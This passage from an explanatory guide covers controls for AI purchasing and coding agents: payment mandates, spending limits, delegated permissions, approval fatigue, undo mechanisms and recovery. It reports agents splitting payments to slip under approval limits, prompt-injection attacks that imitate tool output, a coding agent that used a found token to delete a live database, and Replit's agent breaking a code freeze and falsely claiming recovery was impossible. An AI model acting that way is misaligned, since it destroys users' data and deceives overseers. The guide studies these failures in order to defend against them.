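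Banks and retailers can also stop an agent, whatever its principal has allowed. AP2 lets an issuer challenge a payment through 3-D Secure, the check that sends a cardholder to the bank's app or asks for a code. It also lets a merchant call the user back to confirm an unclear order. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* adds that merchants may choose to deal only with agents they trust. Some retailers have gone to court over uninvited agents. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on its site. Retailers can also choose whether to support mandates. Under *AP2 mandates*, in the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shops, each business declares whether it supports them.

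### Splitting and double spending

An agent can get round a limit on single payments by making more of them. Suppose the garden firm's agent wants a $480 pump and the approval threshold is $50. It could pay in ten instalments of $48, and no person would review any of them. The agent could do this without being dishonest. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may treat the limit as an obstacle, and a seller may suggest the instalments.

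The remedy is to apply the approval threshold to a running total. If the firm requires approval once payments to any one supplier pass $50 in a week, the second instalment triggers a request. Without that rule, the daily cap of $300 would stop only the seventh instalment, after the firm had paid $288 towards a pump it may not want. The firm still needs an overall limit, because a seller can divide the bill among several payee names.

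AP2 blocks one kind of splitting by requiring the list of goods in an open checkout mandate to match a single checkout. According to its documentation, a future version could allow the list to be spread over several checkouts, but would need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

A cap on total spending works only if someone keeps a running total. Suppose an open mandate has a budget of $300, allows payments of up to $250, and does not specify a card or wallet. An agent misled by planted instructions signs a $250 checkout with each of two suppliers, using a different credential provider for each. Neither provider has a record of an earlier payment, so both approve $250 as within the $300 budget, and the agent spends $500.

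AP2 requires verifiers to count earlier payments but does not specify who keeps the count when there are several verifiers. Its main defence is a rule that the agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates under one open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the repeat payments that the recurrence constraint is meant to allow. AP2 places this duty on the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, which it also treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to.

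AP2 suggests a sounder arrangement, in which conventional code inspects every closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This helps a firm that controls the code, but not a provider that has to rely on a stranger's agent. Providers' own checks may also be incomplete. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for a small vendor's mandate checker, states that the product records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but does not yet enforce them across payments, so a signed budget can only show overspending after it has happened.

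AP2 lets a firm restrict a mandate to one payment instrument, so the firm can close most of this gap by choosing a virtual card with its own $300 limit. Both $250 payments then go to the same issuer, which declines the second because it would bring the total to $500. The mandate still controls what the agent may buy and from whom.

### Bad payments within the limits

Several acceptable payments can add up to something the firm would have refused. The purchasing agent might buy a $30 domain name, $40 of web hosting and $50 of advertising, and so launch a promotion that nobody at the firm approved. Each payment is small, goes to a legitimate supplier and stays within the daily spending cap.

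Payment controls rarely catch a harmful series of payments when each payment is allowed on its own. According to InfoQ, Cloudflare's controls apply to single payments and leave sequences to the software above them. Wang's AESP checks each payment's amount, time of day, recipient, blockchain and transaction type, whether it is the first payment under the policy, the remaining balance and the budget. Wang's planned evaluation includes about 50 attacks whose payments pass all eight checks, such as a rapid series that uses up the day's allowance within minutes. Wang expects such attacks to account for much of the human review, but the published algorithm lets any payment that passes every check go through without review.

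The firm's own software is the best place for rules about sequences of purchases, because it can keep the whole history. It could require approval for the first payment on any new project, give each project a separate card, or impose an hour's delay after three purchases in quick succession. AP2 would let developers write such a constraint, but a merchant or credential provider would struggle to apply it. For privacy, AP2 requires the agent to disclose only what each party needs to check the current purchase, so a merchant doesn't see the others in the sequence.

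Other purchases stay within every limit but are not what the user wanted, as with Wagman's ruined holiday. The remedy is to put more of the user's wishes into the mandate, and Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". An open standard described in PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and holds riskier choices until a person approves them.

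More detailed conditions leave less room for bad purchases, but they cause more interruptions, and many wishes are hard to express as conditions that code can check. To check "close to the beach", for example, the code needs a maximum distance, and somebody has to supply the hotel's true location. AP2 lets the merchant or the credential provider return an error that brings the user back in, but a merchant has little reason to question a sale it wants.

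AP2 also does not settle who pays for an unwanted purchase. Its mandates and receipts show what each party saw and signed, which is useful evidence in a dispute. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), this does not help a user whose agent has bought something the user never approved. Whether the firm can get its money back depends on refund terms and card rules.

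### Budgets for sub-agents

A purchasing agent that starts sub-agents has to divide its budget among them, or their limits can add up to more than its own. AESP prevents this with software that the agent cannot alter, which accepts a sub-agent's policy only if it can reserve the new limit from the parent's remaining budget. If the purchasing agent has $300 for the day and starts sub-agents to buy compost, pots and tools, their limits can total at most $300.

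| Step | Parent's free budget with reservation | Parent's free budget without reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | $300 | $300 |
| Compost agent receives $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Pots agent receives $100 | $50 | $300 |
| Tools agent asks for $100 | $50 (request refused) | $300 (request granted) |
| Most that all four agents can spend | $300 | $650 |

If the system doesn't reserve the sub-agents' limits out of the parent's budget, the three sub-agents can spend a combined $350 and the parent can still spend its own $300. Checking the sub-agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has a lower limit than the parent.

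Simultaneous requests can also cause overspending in a shared budget. Suppose two sub-agents share a $300 budget and request $200 and $180 at the same time. If the software reads the total for both before it records either, both requests appear to fit and the firm spends $380. AESP prevents this by checking the total and reserving the money in a single step, with no other request in between. Once a signed payment has left the signing software, AESP keeps the money reserved even if the payment seems to have failed, because the agent could still submit it. For the same reason, the firm should not return a finished sub-agent's unspent money to the parent while any of its signed payments could still go through.

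These guarantees fail if an agent can call the signing function directly, because it then bypasses the policy checks. The principal can freeze an agent at any time, but a freeze does not recall payments the agent has already signed. AESP also requires the human principal to sign the policy of every sub-agent, which is manageable for three sub-agents but not when an agent starts dozens an hour. Wang has published working code with 208 tests and a plan for an experiment with 1,500 simulated requests, but no results, so nobody yet knows how many harmful payments the checks would stop or how many legitimate ones they would delay.

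The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A firm that uses AP2 with sub-agents must therefore either keep the ledger itself or give each sub-agent its own virtual card and have the issuer cap the account the cards share.

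## Granting access in stages

Spending caps do not protect the garden firm's customer list, so the firm also has to limit what each agent can read, change and send. Granting access in stages works only if the firm can revoke it and no agent can expand its own access.

### Ideas from access control

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Following it limits the damage from an accident or an attack, and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. *Overlaying Governance* therefore recommends limiting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing every permitted action. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals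 but not budgets, and only for ten seconds.

One way to grant narrow permissions is the capability, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object, such as a file, and permits certain operations on it. It works like a key, whereas the more common access list names who may use the object. If the purchasing agent has no capability for the customer table, instructions on a web page cannot make it open the table.

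Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* explains why the difference matters. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing file. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

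Capabilities do not fully protect an agent. If an agent holds a capability for the customer table, a seller's web page can still trick the agent into using it. The firm also has to withhold that capability from every job that does not need it.

An agent that passes on access needs a way to narrow it. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published a design called macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. Suppose the firm's database server issues one to the purchasing agent:

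1. The server computes a signature *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *id*) from its secret key *K* and the token's identifier. *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The purchasing agent adds a restriction *c*₁, "address table only", and computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁). It passes the token to a sub-agent with *s*₁ in place of *s*₀.
3. The sub-agent can add "until 5 p.m." in the same way. It cannot remove "address table only", because that would take *s*₀, which it never received.
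4. When the sub-agent presents the token, the server recomputes the signatures from *K* and checks every restriction.

The purchasing agent can add limits to its macaroon without contacting the server. OAuth, the usual standard for letting an app act for a user without the user's password, is less convenient. According to *Overlaying Governance*, nobody can change an OAuth token's contents after it is issued, and a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. But anyone who steals a basic macaroon can use it, which is a good reason to add an early expiry.

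### Narrowing authority along a chain

*Bounded Agents* applies attenuation to the whole chain from a user to an agent to its sub-agents. Software outside the agents keeps four lists for each agent: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When an agent delegates, the software gives the sub-agent only those entries from the first three lists that the sub-agent's role also allows. Forbidden combinations can be added to the fourth list but not removed.

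| | Garden firm | Purchasing agent | Address sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Customer database, supplier accounts, mailbox | Address table, supplier accounts, mailbox | Address table |
| Actions | Read, edit, delete, buy, send | Read, edit, buy, send | Read, edit |
| Data | All | Addresses and prices | Addresses |
| Forbidden combinations | None | Reading addresses and emailing outsiders | Reading addresses and emailing outsiders |

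The chain also carries a delegation budget. It has six ceilings, which the agents cannot raise:

- how many times agents may pass the work on
- the total damage within reach, or blast radius
- the number of irreversible effects
- the most sensitive class of data
- how far agents may combine actions across domains, such as email and payments
- the computing cost

The blast-radius ceiling works like a budget for damage, and each resource an agent uses draws on it. Resources are scored between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems they affect, how hard the harm is to undo and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's illustrative figures, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40 and a customer record 0.72. By default, a delegate's ceiling is 0.7 times its delegator's. If the garden firm starts with a ceiling of 2, the purchasing agent gets 1.4 and the address sub-agent gets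 0.98, which is enough to use a customer record once. A further sub-agent would get 0.69, which is too little to use one. What an agent uses also counts against the agents below it, so if the purchasing agent has already used the shared document, the address sub-agent has only 0.58 left and cannot use the customer record either.

The factor of 0.7 is a convention rather than a measured value. The paper's proof requires only that the ceiling never rises. With a fixed factor, a long chain may run out of authority before it reaches the agent that does the work. Setting each ceiling by the task would make more sense. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a draft specification, applies the same never-widen rule to time, so a sub-agent's access cannot outlast its parent's.

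Rules that forbid certain combinations of actions address a confused-deputy problem that separate permissions miss. An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and good reasons to email outsiders, but an attacker can get it to do one and then the other. In its main test, *Bounded Agents* assumes that the attacker already controls the model and inserts the attacker's action right after the agent's first legitimate step. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts without the rules, depending on the type of work, and in none with them. In a separate benchmark, the rules blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% got through when a single forbidden pair was missing from the list. Even with the rules, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded because they needed only one permitted action.

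The rules also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The software's record of earlier actions covers only one session, so an agent could read the customer list in one session and send it in the next.

Sub-agents also make it harder to check whether an action is what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. A sub-agent gets its instructions from its parent agent, and they look like the user's own to a checker that sees only the sub-agent's work. Anthropic therefore checks a task when the parent hands it over, while the checker can still compare it with the user's request. A second check reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case a web page or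 file misled it, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

### Checking each action before it happens

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function, such as a bank transfer, with particular values. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of an agent's permissions and limits. Software outside the model intercepts every tool call and goes through these steps:

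1. It confirms that the passport is active.
2. It confirms that the passport includes this type of action.
3. It finds the policy for that type of action and confirms that the agent has passed the identity checks the policy requires.
4. It compares the call with the policy's rules, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients.
5. It refers the call to a person if the passport requires approval.

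The software blocks the call if any of the first four steps fails. The fifth step is in the specification, but the software did not yet implement it. A check took a median of 53 milliseconds. It uses no language model, so an attacker cannot change the result with persuasive wording.

Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest where players tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make payments it should have refused. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any payment, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because players chose which levels to attempt, and the hardest level gave the agent no permission to pay anyone and a limit of $0, so any working block would have stopped every attempt.

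In a fairer follow-up test, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, the models alone paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. In 112 of the 140 failures, the attackers had typed text that imitated the output of a verification tool and seemed to confirm the recipient. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models. It did not affect the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list.

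The check would let through a payment to a listed recipient who isn't owed any money. The benchmark contains only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the check would block. The passport's first version also evaluates each call separately, which lets a series of small transfers pass, and it has no rules for chains of agents. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software, so tests by outsiders would be useful.

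### A ladder of permissions

Once outside software enforces the limits, the firm can widen them in stages. For the purchasing agent, the stages might be these:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read supplier catalogues and stock levels | Its summaries match the sources |
| Draft | Write orders and emails for a person to check and send | The person could have sent the drafts unchanged |
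| Send | Send enquiries to listed suppliers | Checks on the sent messages find no errors |
| Execute | Place and pay for orders within the spending caps | |

Each stage should produce evidence about how the agent will perform in the next. Drafting does this well, because the person sees exactly what the agent would have sent. The reading stage is a poor guide to drafting, since an agent can summarise catalogues perfectly and still write bad orders. The firm should therefore treat the first drafts as a new test.

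The firm should promote an agent for one kind of task at a time, under a rule written beforehand, so that the standard doesn't drop when staff are busy. Demotion should be quicker. The firm should demote the agent as soon as a serious error is confirmed, and suspend the permission while someone investigates a suspected one. Claude Code has a small-scale version of this rule: according to Anthropic, the agent has to stop and go back to a person after the automatic checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

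Permissions should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless somebody renews them. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools should end a permission early.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets out a more formal ladder for personal assistants:

| Level | Permission | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendar | None |
| 1 | Draft, with no outside effect | One verified review cycle |
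| 2 | Send email, messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents |
| 3 | Run code, change the workspace, call paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and a budget reserve |
| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete, contact third parties | A person's approval for each action |

An agent's reputation is a running average of its review scores. The new reputation is (1 − η) times the old one plus η times the latest score, where η is the latest review's weight. Each score combines verified success, speed, cost and audit results. In the simulations, a review takes place every 100 tasks. A verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation leads to demotion.

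Su does not derive the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, and their meaning is unclear. The default score multiplies its four parts, so an agent that never makes a mistake but gets 0.7 for speed has the same overall score as one that is fast, cheap and clean in its audits but fails 30% of its tasks. The garden firm might let the slow agent send email, but surely not the unreliable one. The average can also hide a recent decline. With η at 0.2, an agent with a reputation of 0.95 that scores 0.3 in a review still has 0.82, and it stays at level 3 unless somebody has verified an incident.

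The reputation belongs to the agent's identity, but the system picks a smaller or larger model for each task, so an agent could earn its permissions with the large model and then use them with the small one.

The order of the levels will not suit every firm either. Level 0 includes all files and mail, but reading the customer list is one of the most dangerous things an agent could do at the garden firm. Level 3 allows an agent to run code, which can send, delete or pay, so the agent could bypass the approval rule at level 4 unless something else restricts the code.

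Su tested the ladder only in simulation. Replacing it with a fixed level 2 cut the share of successful tasks from 81% to 66%, because the agent lacked permission for some complex tasks. This is evidence that giving an agent too little authority makes it fail more tasks, but it doesn't help determine whether 0.7 or 0.8 is safe.

### How much a clean record proves

A better threshold starts from the failure rate the firm can accept. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

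*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 59 clean runs, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It needs 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, at the same confidence level. A run counts as clean only if somebody has checked it.

Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on the stakes. An agent that fails 1% of the time and makes 200 purchases an hour will make about two bad ones an hour. A small firm may never collect 2,995 checked runs of any one task. If so, it has to keep its exposure low instead of relying on the agent's record.

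The firm also has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If it waits for 59 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually pass, after about 390 runs on average. If it tries 20 such agents for 59 runs each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a clean record by luck. A fairer rule counts failures instead of restarting after them. With one failure, the firm needs 93 runs in total, instead of 59, to support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%.

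Similar runs provide less evidence than independent ones. None of the 69,297 checked runs in Uchibeke's benchmark paid a forbidden recipient, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.0043% if all of them were independent. But the attacks came from only 790 contest sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to be alike. Counting by session gives an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38%, which is almost 90 times as high. This more cautious count is justified because a single session produced 67 of the 140 failures in the runs without the check. Similarly, 299 orders from one supplier's price list provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one test than of 299 independent tests.

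Success on easy tasks is poor evidence about hard ones. In one of Su's trials with real models, a small model completed all 45 tasks in three categories but only nine of 15 scheduling tasks. The 45 successes would have supported an upper bound of 6.4% on the failure rate, yet the model failed 40% of the scheduling tasks. If the purchasing agent completes 59 runs without a failure, of which 50 are reorders of familiar stock and nine are purchases from new suppliers, the firm can claim a failure rate below 5% for that mixture of work, but only below 29% for new suppliers.

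An update to the model raises the same problem, because the old record belongs to a different program. Failures are often specific to one model. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations, 73 attacks got at least one model to pay a forbidden recipient, but none worked on more than five of the 14 models. An updated model may therefore fall for an attack that the previous version resisted. The firm can rerun old tasks after an update to catch obvious faults, but it should still reset the count for promotion to zero. It should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, or at least for notice of changes.

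The formula also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did during the test. This assumption fails if the agent behaved well only to be promoted.

### How people loosen control in practice

Some of the best data on how people extend trust to agents come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study that compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to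 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The study describes "a steady accumulation of trust" and suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. But these figures measure only what users allowed. They don't measure how often the agent did harm, so they cannot show whether it deserved the trust. Part of the rise may come from users changing a default setting that asked them to approve every action. The extra interruptions could mean that experienced users spotted more mistakes, or that they gave the agent harder work. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before their 750th session.

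Users who keep approvals on do not necessarily supervise more closely. People tend to stop reading requests after approving many of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks off.

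A high approval rate could simply mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a language model that judges each action in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own systems and had little to lose. But they probably won't do well enough for a firm to rely on a person who approves dozens of requests a day.

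When Anthropic ran an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for example by treating a request to tidy up some code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

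Anthropic also has some evidence about harm in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is more direct evidence of whether the trust was deserved, but flagged sessions are not a random sample, users chose their own settings, and Anthropic sells the product.

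The garden firm can reduce approval fatigue by asking people less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need more correction, but people probably also read them more carefully. A person at the firm could approve the purchasing agent's plan for the week and let software enforce it. Individual requests would then be rare enough to read, and each approval should cover only what the person saw. *Bounded Agents* limits each approval to one use, for one action with one target and one set of values, so an agent cannot use permission for a $40 order to place a $400 one.

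## Keeping actions reversible

The garden firm can check an agent less closely if it can undo the agent's actions. The firm therefore needs to know, before an agent acts, which effects of a mistake it could not undo.

### Three classes of action

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, sort agents' actions by what happens after a failure. Software can reliably undo a reversible action, such as an edit to a file that keeps its old versions. A compensable action can do harm only up to a known limit, and somebody can repair or repay it. Everything else, including data leaks and final transfers, is effectively irreversible, and Bindschaedler and colleagues would require a person's approval for it.

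The firm can place an action with three questions, which simplify their conditions:

1. Can the firm list everything the action could affect, including what outsiders might do before anyone undoes it? If not, it should treat the action as irreversible.
2. Is there a tested undo that will still work when somebody notices the mistake? If there is, and it leaves no loss, the action is reversible.
3. If some loss would remain, can the firm say beforehand how large it could be and who would repair or repay it? If so, the action is compensable. If not, it is irreversible.

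| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addresses in a copy of the database | Reversible | The firm can discard the copy |
| Delete live customer records, with a tested hourly backup | Compensable | Staff must re-enter up to an hour of changes |
| Delete live customer records, with an untested backup | Irreversible | Nobody knows whether the backup works |
| Order $40 of pots from a shop that accepts returns | Compensable | The firm loses the postage |
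| Send the customer list to a stranger | Irreversible | The stranger can copy it |

Email is hard to classify because its reversibility depends on timing and content. A message is reversible while it waits in the outbox. Once someone has read it, a recall may remove it from the mailbox, but the reader still knows what it contained. A second email can easily correct a wrong delivery date, but nothing can undo the disclosure of a customer list.

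A wrong price on the firm's website is also harder to undo than it looks, because restoring the old price doesn't cancel the orders customers placed at the wrong one. The firm can compensate for the mistake only if something limits those orders, such as the stock on hand.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude final transfers even when a contract caps the payout. That seems too strict for small transfers. A firm can't lose more than $200 on a $200 stablecoin payment, so it could allow the payment without approval if it is prepared to write off the whole amount.

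### Snapshots and undo logs

A snapshot is a full copy of data at one moment. An undo log records every change and the old value, so software can restore the data to any moment the log covers. Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds apps for its users, offers both. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a live database has seven days of continuous history by default, and some plans allow 28. Longer histories use more storage, which customers pay for. Daily snapshots usually cost less, but restoring one can lose up to a day of changes.

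Restoring a database also removes good data. If an agent garbles addresses at 10 a.m. and the firm returns the database to its 10 a.m. state at 4 p.m., it loses six hours of genuine orders. Replit lets customers look through the old data before restoring it, so the firm could find the damaged rows and correct only those.

An undo log is no use if its history expires before anyone notices the damage, so a seven-day window gives little protection to a firm that checks its records once a month. Backups can also fail without anybody knowing. In October 2026, an agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor". A firm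 can find such a fault in advance by restoring a backup to a spare database every month or so.

### Staging a change

Staging means preparing a change where it has no effect yet, inspecting it, and then applying it. The data-cleaning agent could work on a copy while the firm's software lists every altered row for a person to approve. This takes up the reviewer's time and delays the work.

Staged changes can go out of date. Suppose the agent drafts its corrections at 11 a.m., a customer updates her address at noon, and the firm applies the batch at 1 p.m. The batch overwrites the new address with the old one, and no error appears. The software should record which version of each row the agent read, and reject the change if the row has since been updated. Staging also gives no protection if the agent can reach the live data by another route.

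### Compensating actions

Some steps take effect at once but can be reversed by a later step, as when a booking is cancelled. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each completed step with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If *T*₃ fails, the software runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

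Suppose the purchasing agent books a $400 stand at a trade fair and then a van, but finds that the hotel is full. It cancels the van for free and the stand for a $40 fee. Using a saga means paying fees like this one, and somebody also has to write and maintain a compensating action for every step.

A compensating action can expire unnoticed. If the fair stops accepting cancellations at noon and the hotel booking fails at 1 p.m., the firm loses $400, although its software still lists "cancel the stand" as an available step. The agent should therefore leave the booking that is hardest to cancel until last. Lost replies can also cause problems. If the fair accepts the booking but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may book a second stand. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the fair's system detect a repeated request.

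### Delays and cancellation windows

A delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it becomes final. The firm might hold the first payment to any new supplier for 24 hours. This does little harm if the supplier can wait, but it doesn't work for anything the firm needs at once. For a stablecoin payment, the delay, like a cap, has to come before the agent's key is used to sign.

A delay protects the firm only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. If the firm reviews pending payments once a day and holds each for 12 hours, about half will become final before anyone sees them, assuming they arrive evenly through the day. Even a 48-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before the office opens on Monday.

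The delay also has to cover the route the agent uses. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's live database at the cloud host Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them in its dashboard, but carried out API deletions immediately. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion on April 13, an employee explained this difference to another customer.

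PocketOS's backups did not help at first either. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that they were on the same storage volume as the live data, and one command deleted both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway initially indicated it could not recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours too.

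### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine these techniques in software that sits between an agent and its tools. It groups actions that belong together into a transaction, such as booking a flight, hotel and car and then emailing a confirmation. An adapter for each tool specifies how to treat its actions:

- Reversible actions, such as reservations, happen immediately. If the transaction fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order.
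- Bufferable actions, such as writing local files, wait in a staging area.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, wait behind a gate, and the agent receives only a notice that they are in the queue.

When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of actions and waits for earlier work on the same records to finish. If a record the agent relied on has changed, Atomix cancels the transaction and tries again. Otherwise, it releases the email and keeps the reservations.

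In one experiment, GPT-4.1 handled 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer while the researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of going wrong. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with 7% with sagas and none without protection. A simpler method, which restores a saved state and replays the work, reached 53%, or one task fewer than Atomix. The agent completed only 60% of a smaller set of tasks when no tool calls went wrong, so most of the remaining failures probably had little to do with recovery.

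The methods differed more on irreversible actions. Mohammadi and colleagues made 500 attempts to send messages that the system should have held back, because the work behind them had failed or been abandoned:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Restore and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

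Every method also delivered all 500 legitimate messages. The 500 unwanted messages came from five causes, such as a timeout or outdated data, each repeated 100 times. Sagas failed on four of the causes and replay on two. The experiment therefore shows which causes each method handles, but Atomix's zero failures are little evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary use. Two older methods also stopped all 500 unwanted messages, but they needed more code for each tool.

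Classification is the weak point, given the 300 failures in the last row, so the firm, not the agent, should decide each tool's class. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does. For example, one email may be sent before a second one fails. Atomix doesn't check whether a plan is sensible, either. If an agent decided to delete the customer table and completed every step, Atomix would let the deletion stand unless the firm had added its own check.

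### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), however, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people.

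The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission after some database queries came back empty, and that it had "panicked". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But the damage was possible because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and because the app used one database for both development and live data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two.

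When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Both statements were false. On July 19 Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", according to The Register, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Replit's quick-start guide had already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, as The Stack (2025) pointed out. SaaStr's account adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin got his data back and lost mainly time, but the harm would have been much greater if he had believed the agent.

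The agent broke another freeze on July 20, seconds after Lemkin had complained that nobody could enforce one. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and restricting the agent to development by default. It also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking changes.

Because of the separation, rolling back to a checkpoint now restores only the code and the development database. The live database needs a separate restore, so someone who followed Lemkin's 2025 recovery steps today would not get the live data back. The garden firm should keep its own recovery instructions where the agent cannot edit them, and test them again whenever its supplier changes the product.

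### Who can reverse a payment

The firm can restore its own database without asking anyone, but it can recover a payment only if the seller returns it or somebody else has the power to take it back. For card payments, the card issuer has that power. When the cardholder disputes a charge, the issuer claims the money back from the seller's bank in a chargeback. The cardholder needs a recognised ground, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, or goods that did not match their description. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence, and the card network decides if the two banks still disagree.

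| Payment | Who can take the money back from an unwilling seller | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The issuer, on a recognised ground | A refund under the shop's own policy |
| Instant bank transfer | Normally nobody | A refund from the payer's bank if the payer did not authorise the transfer |
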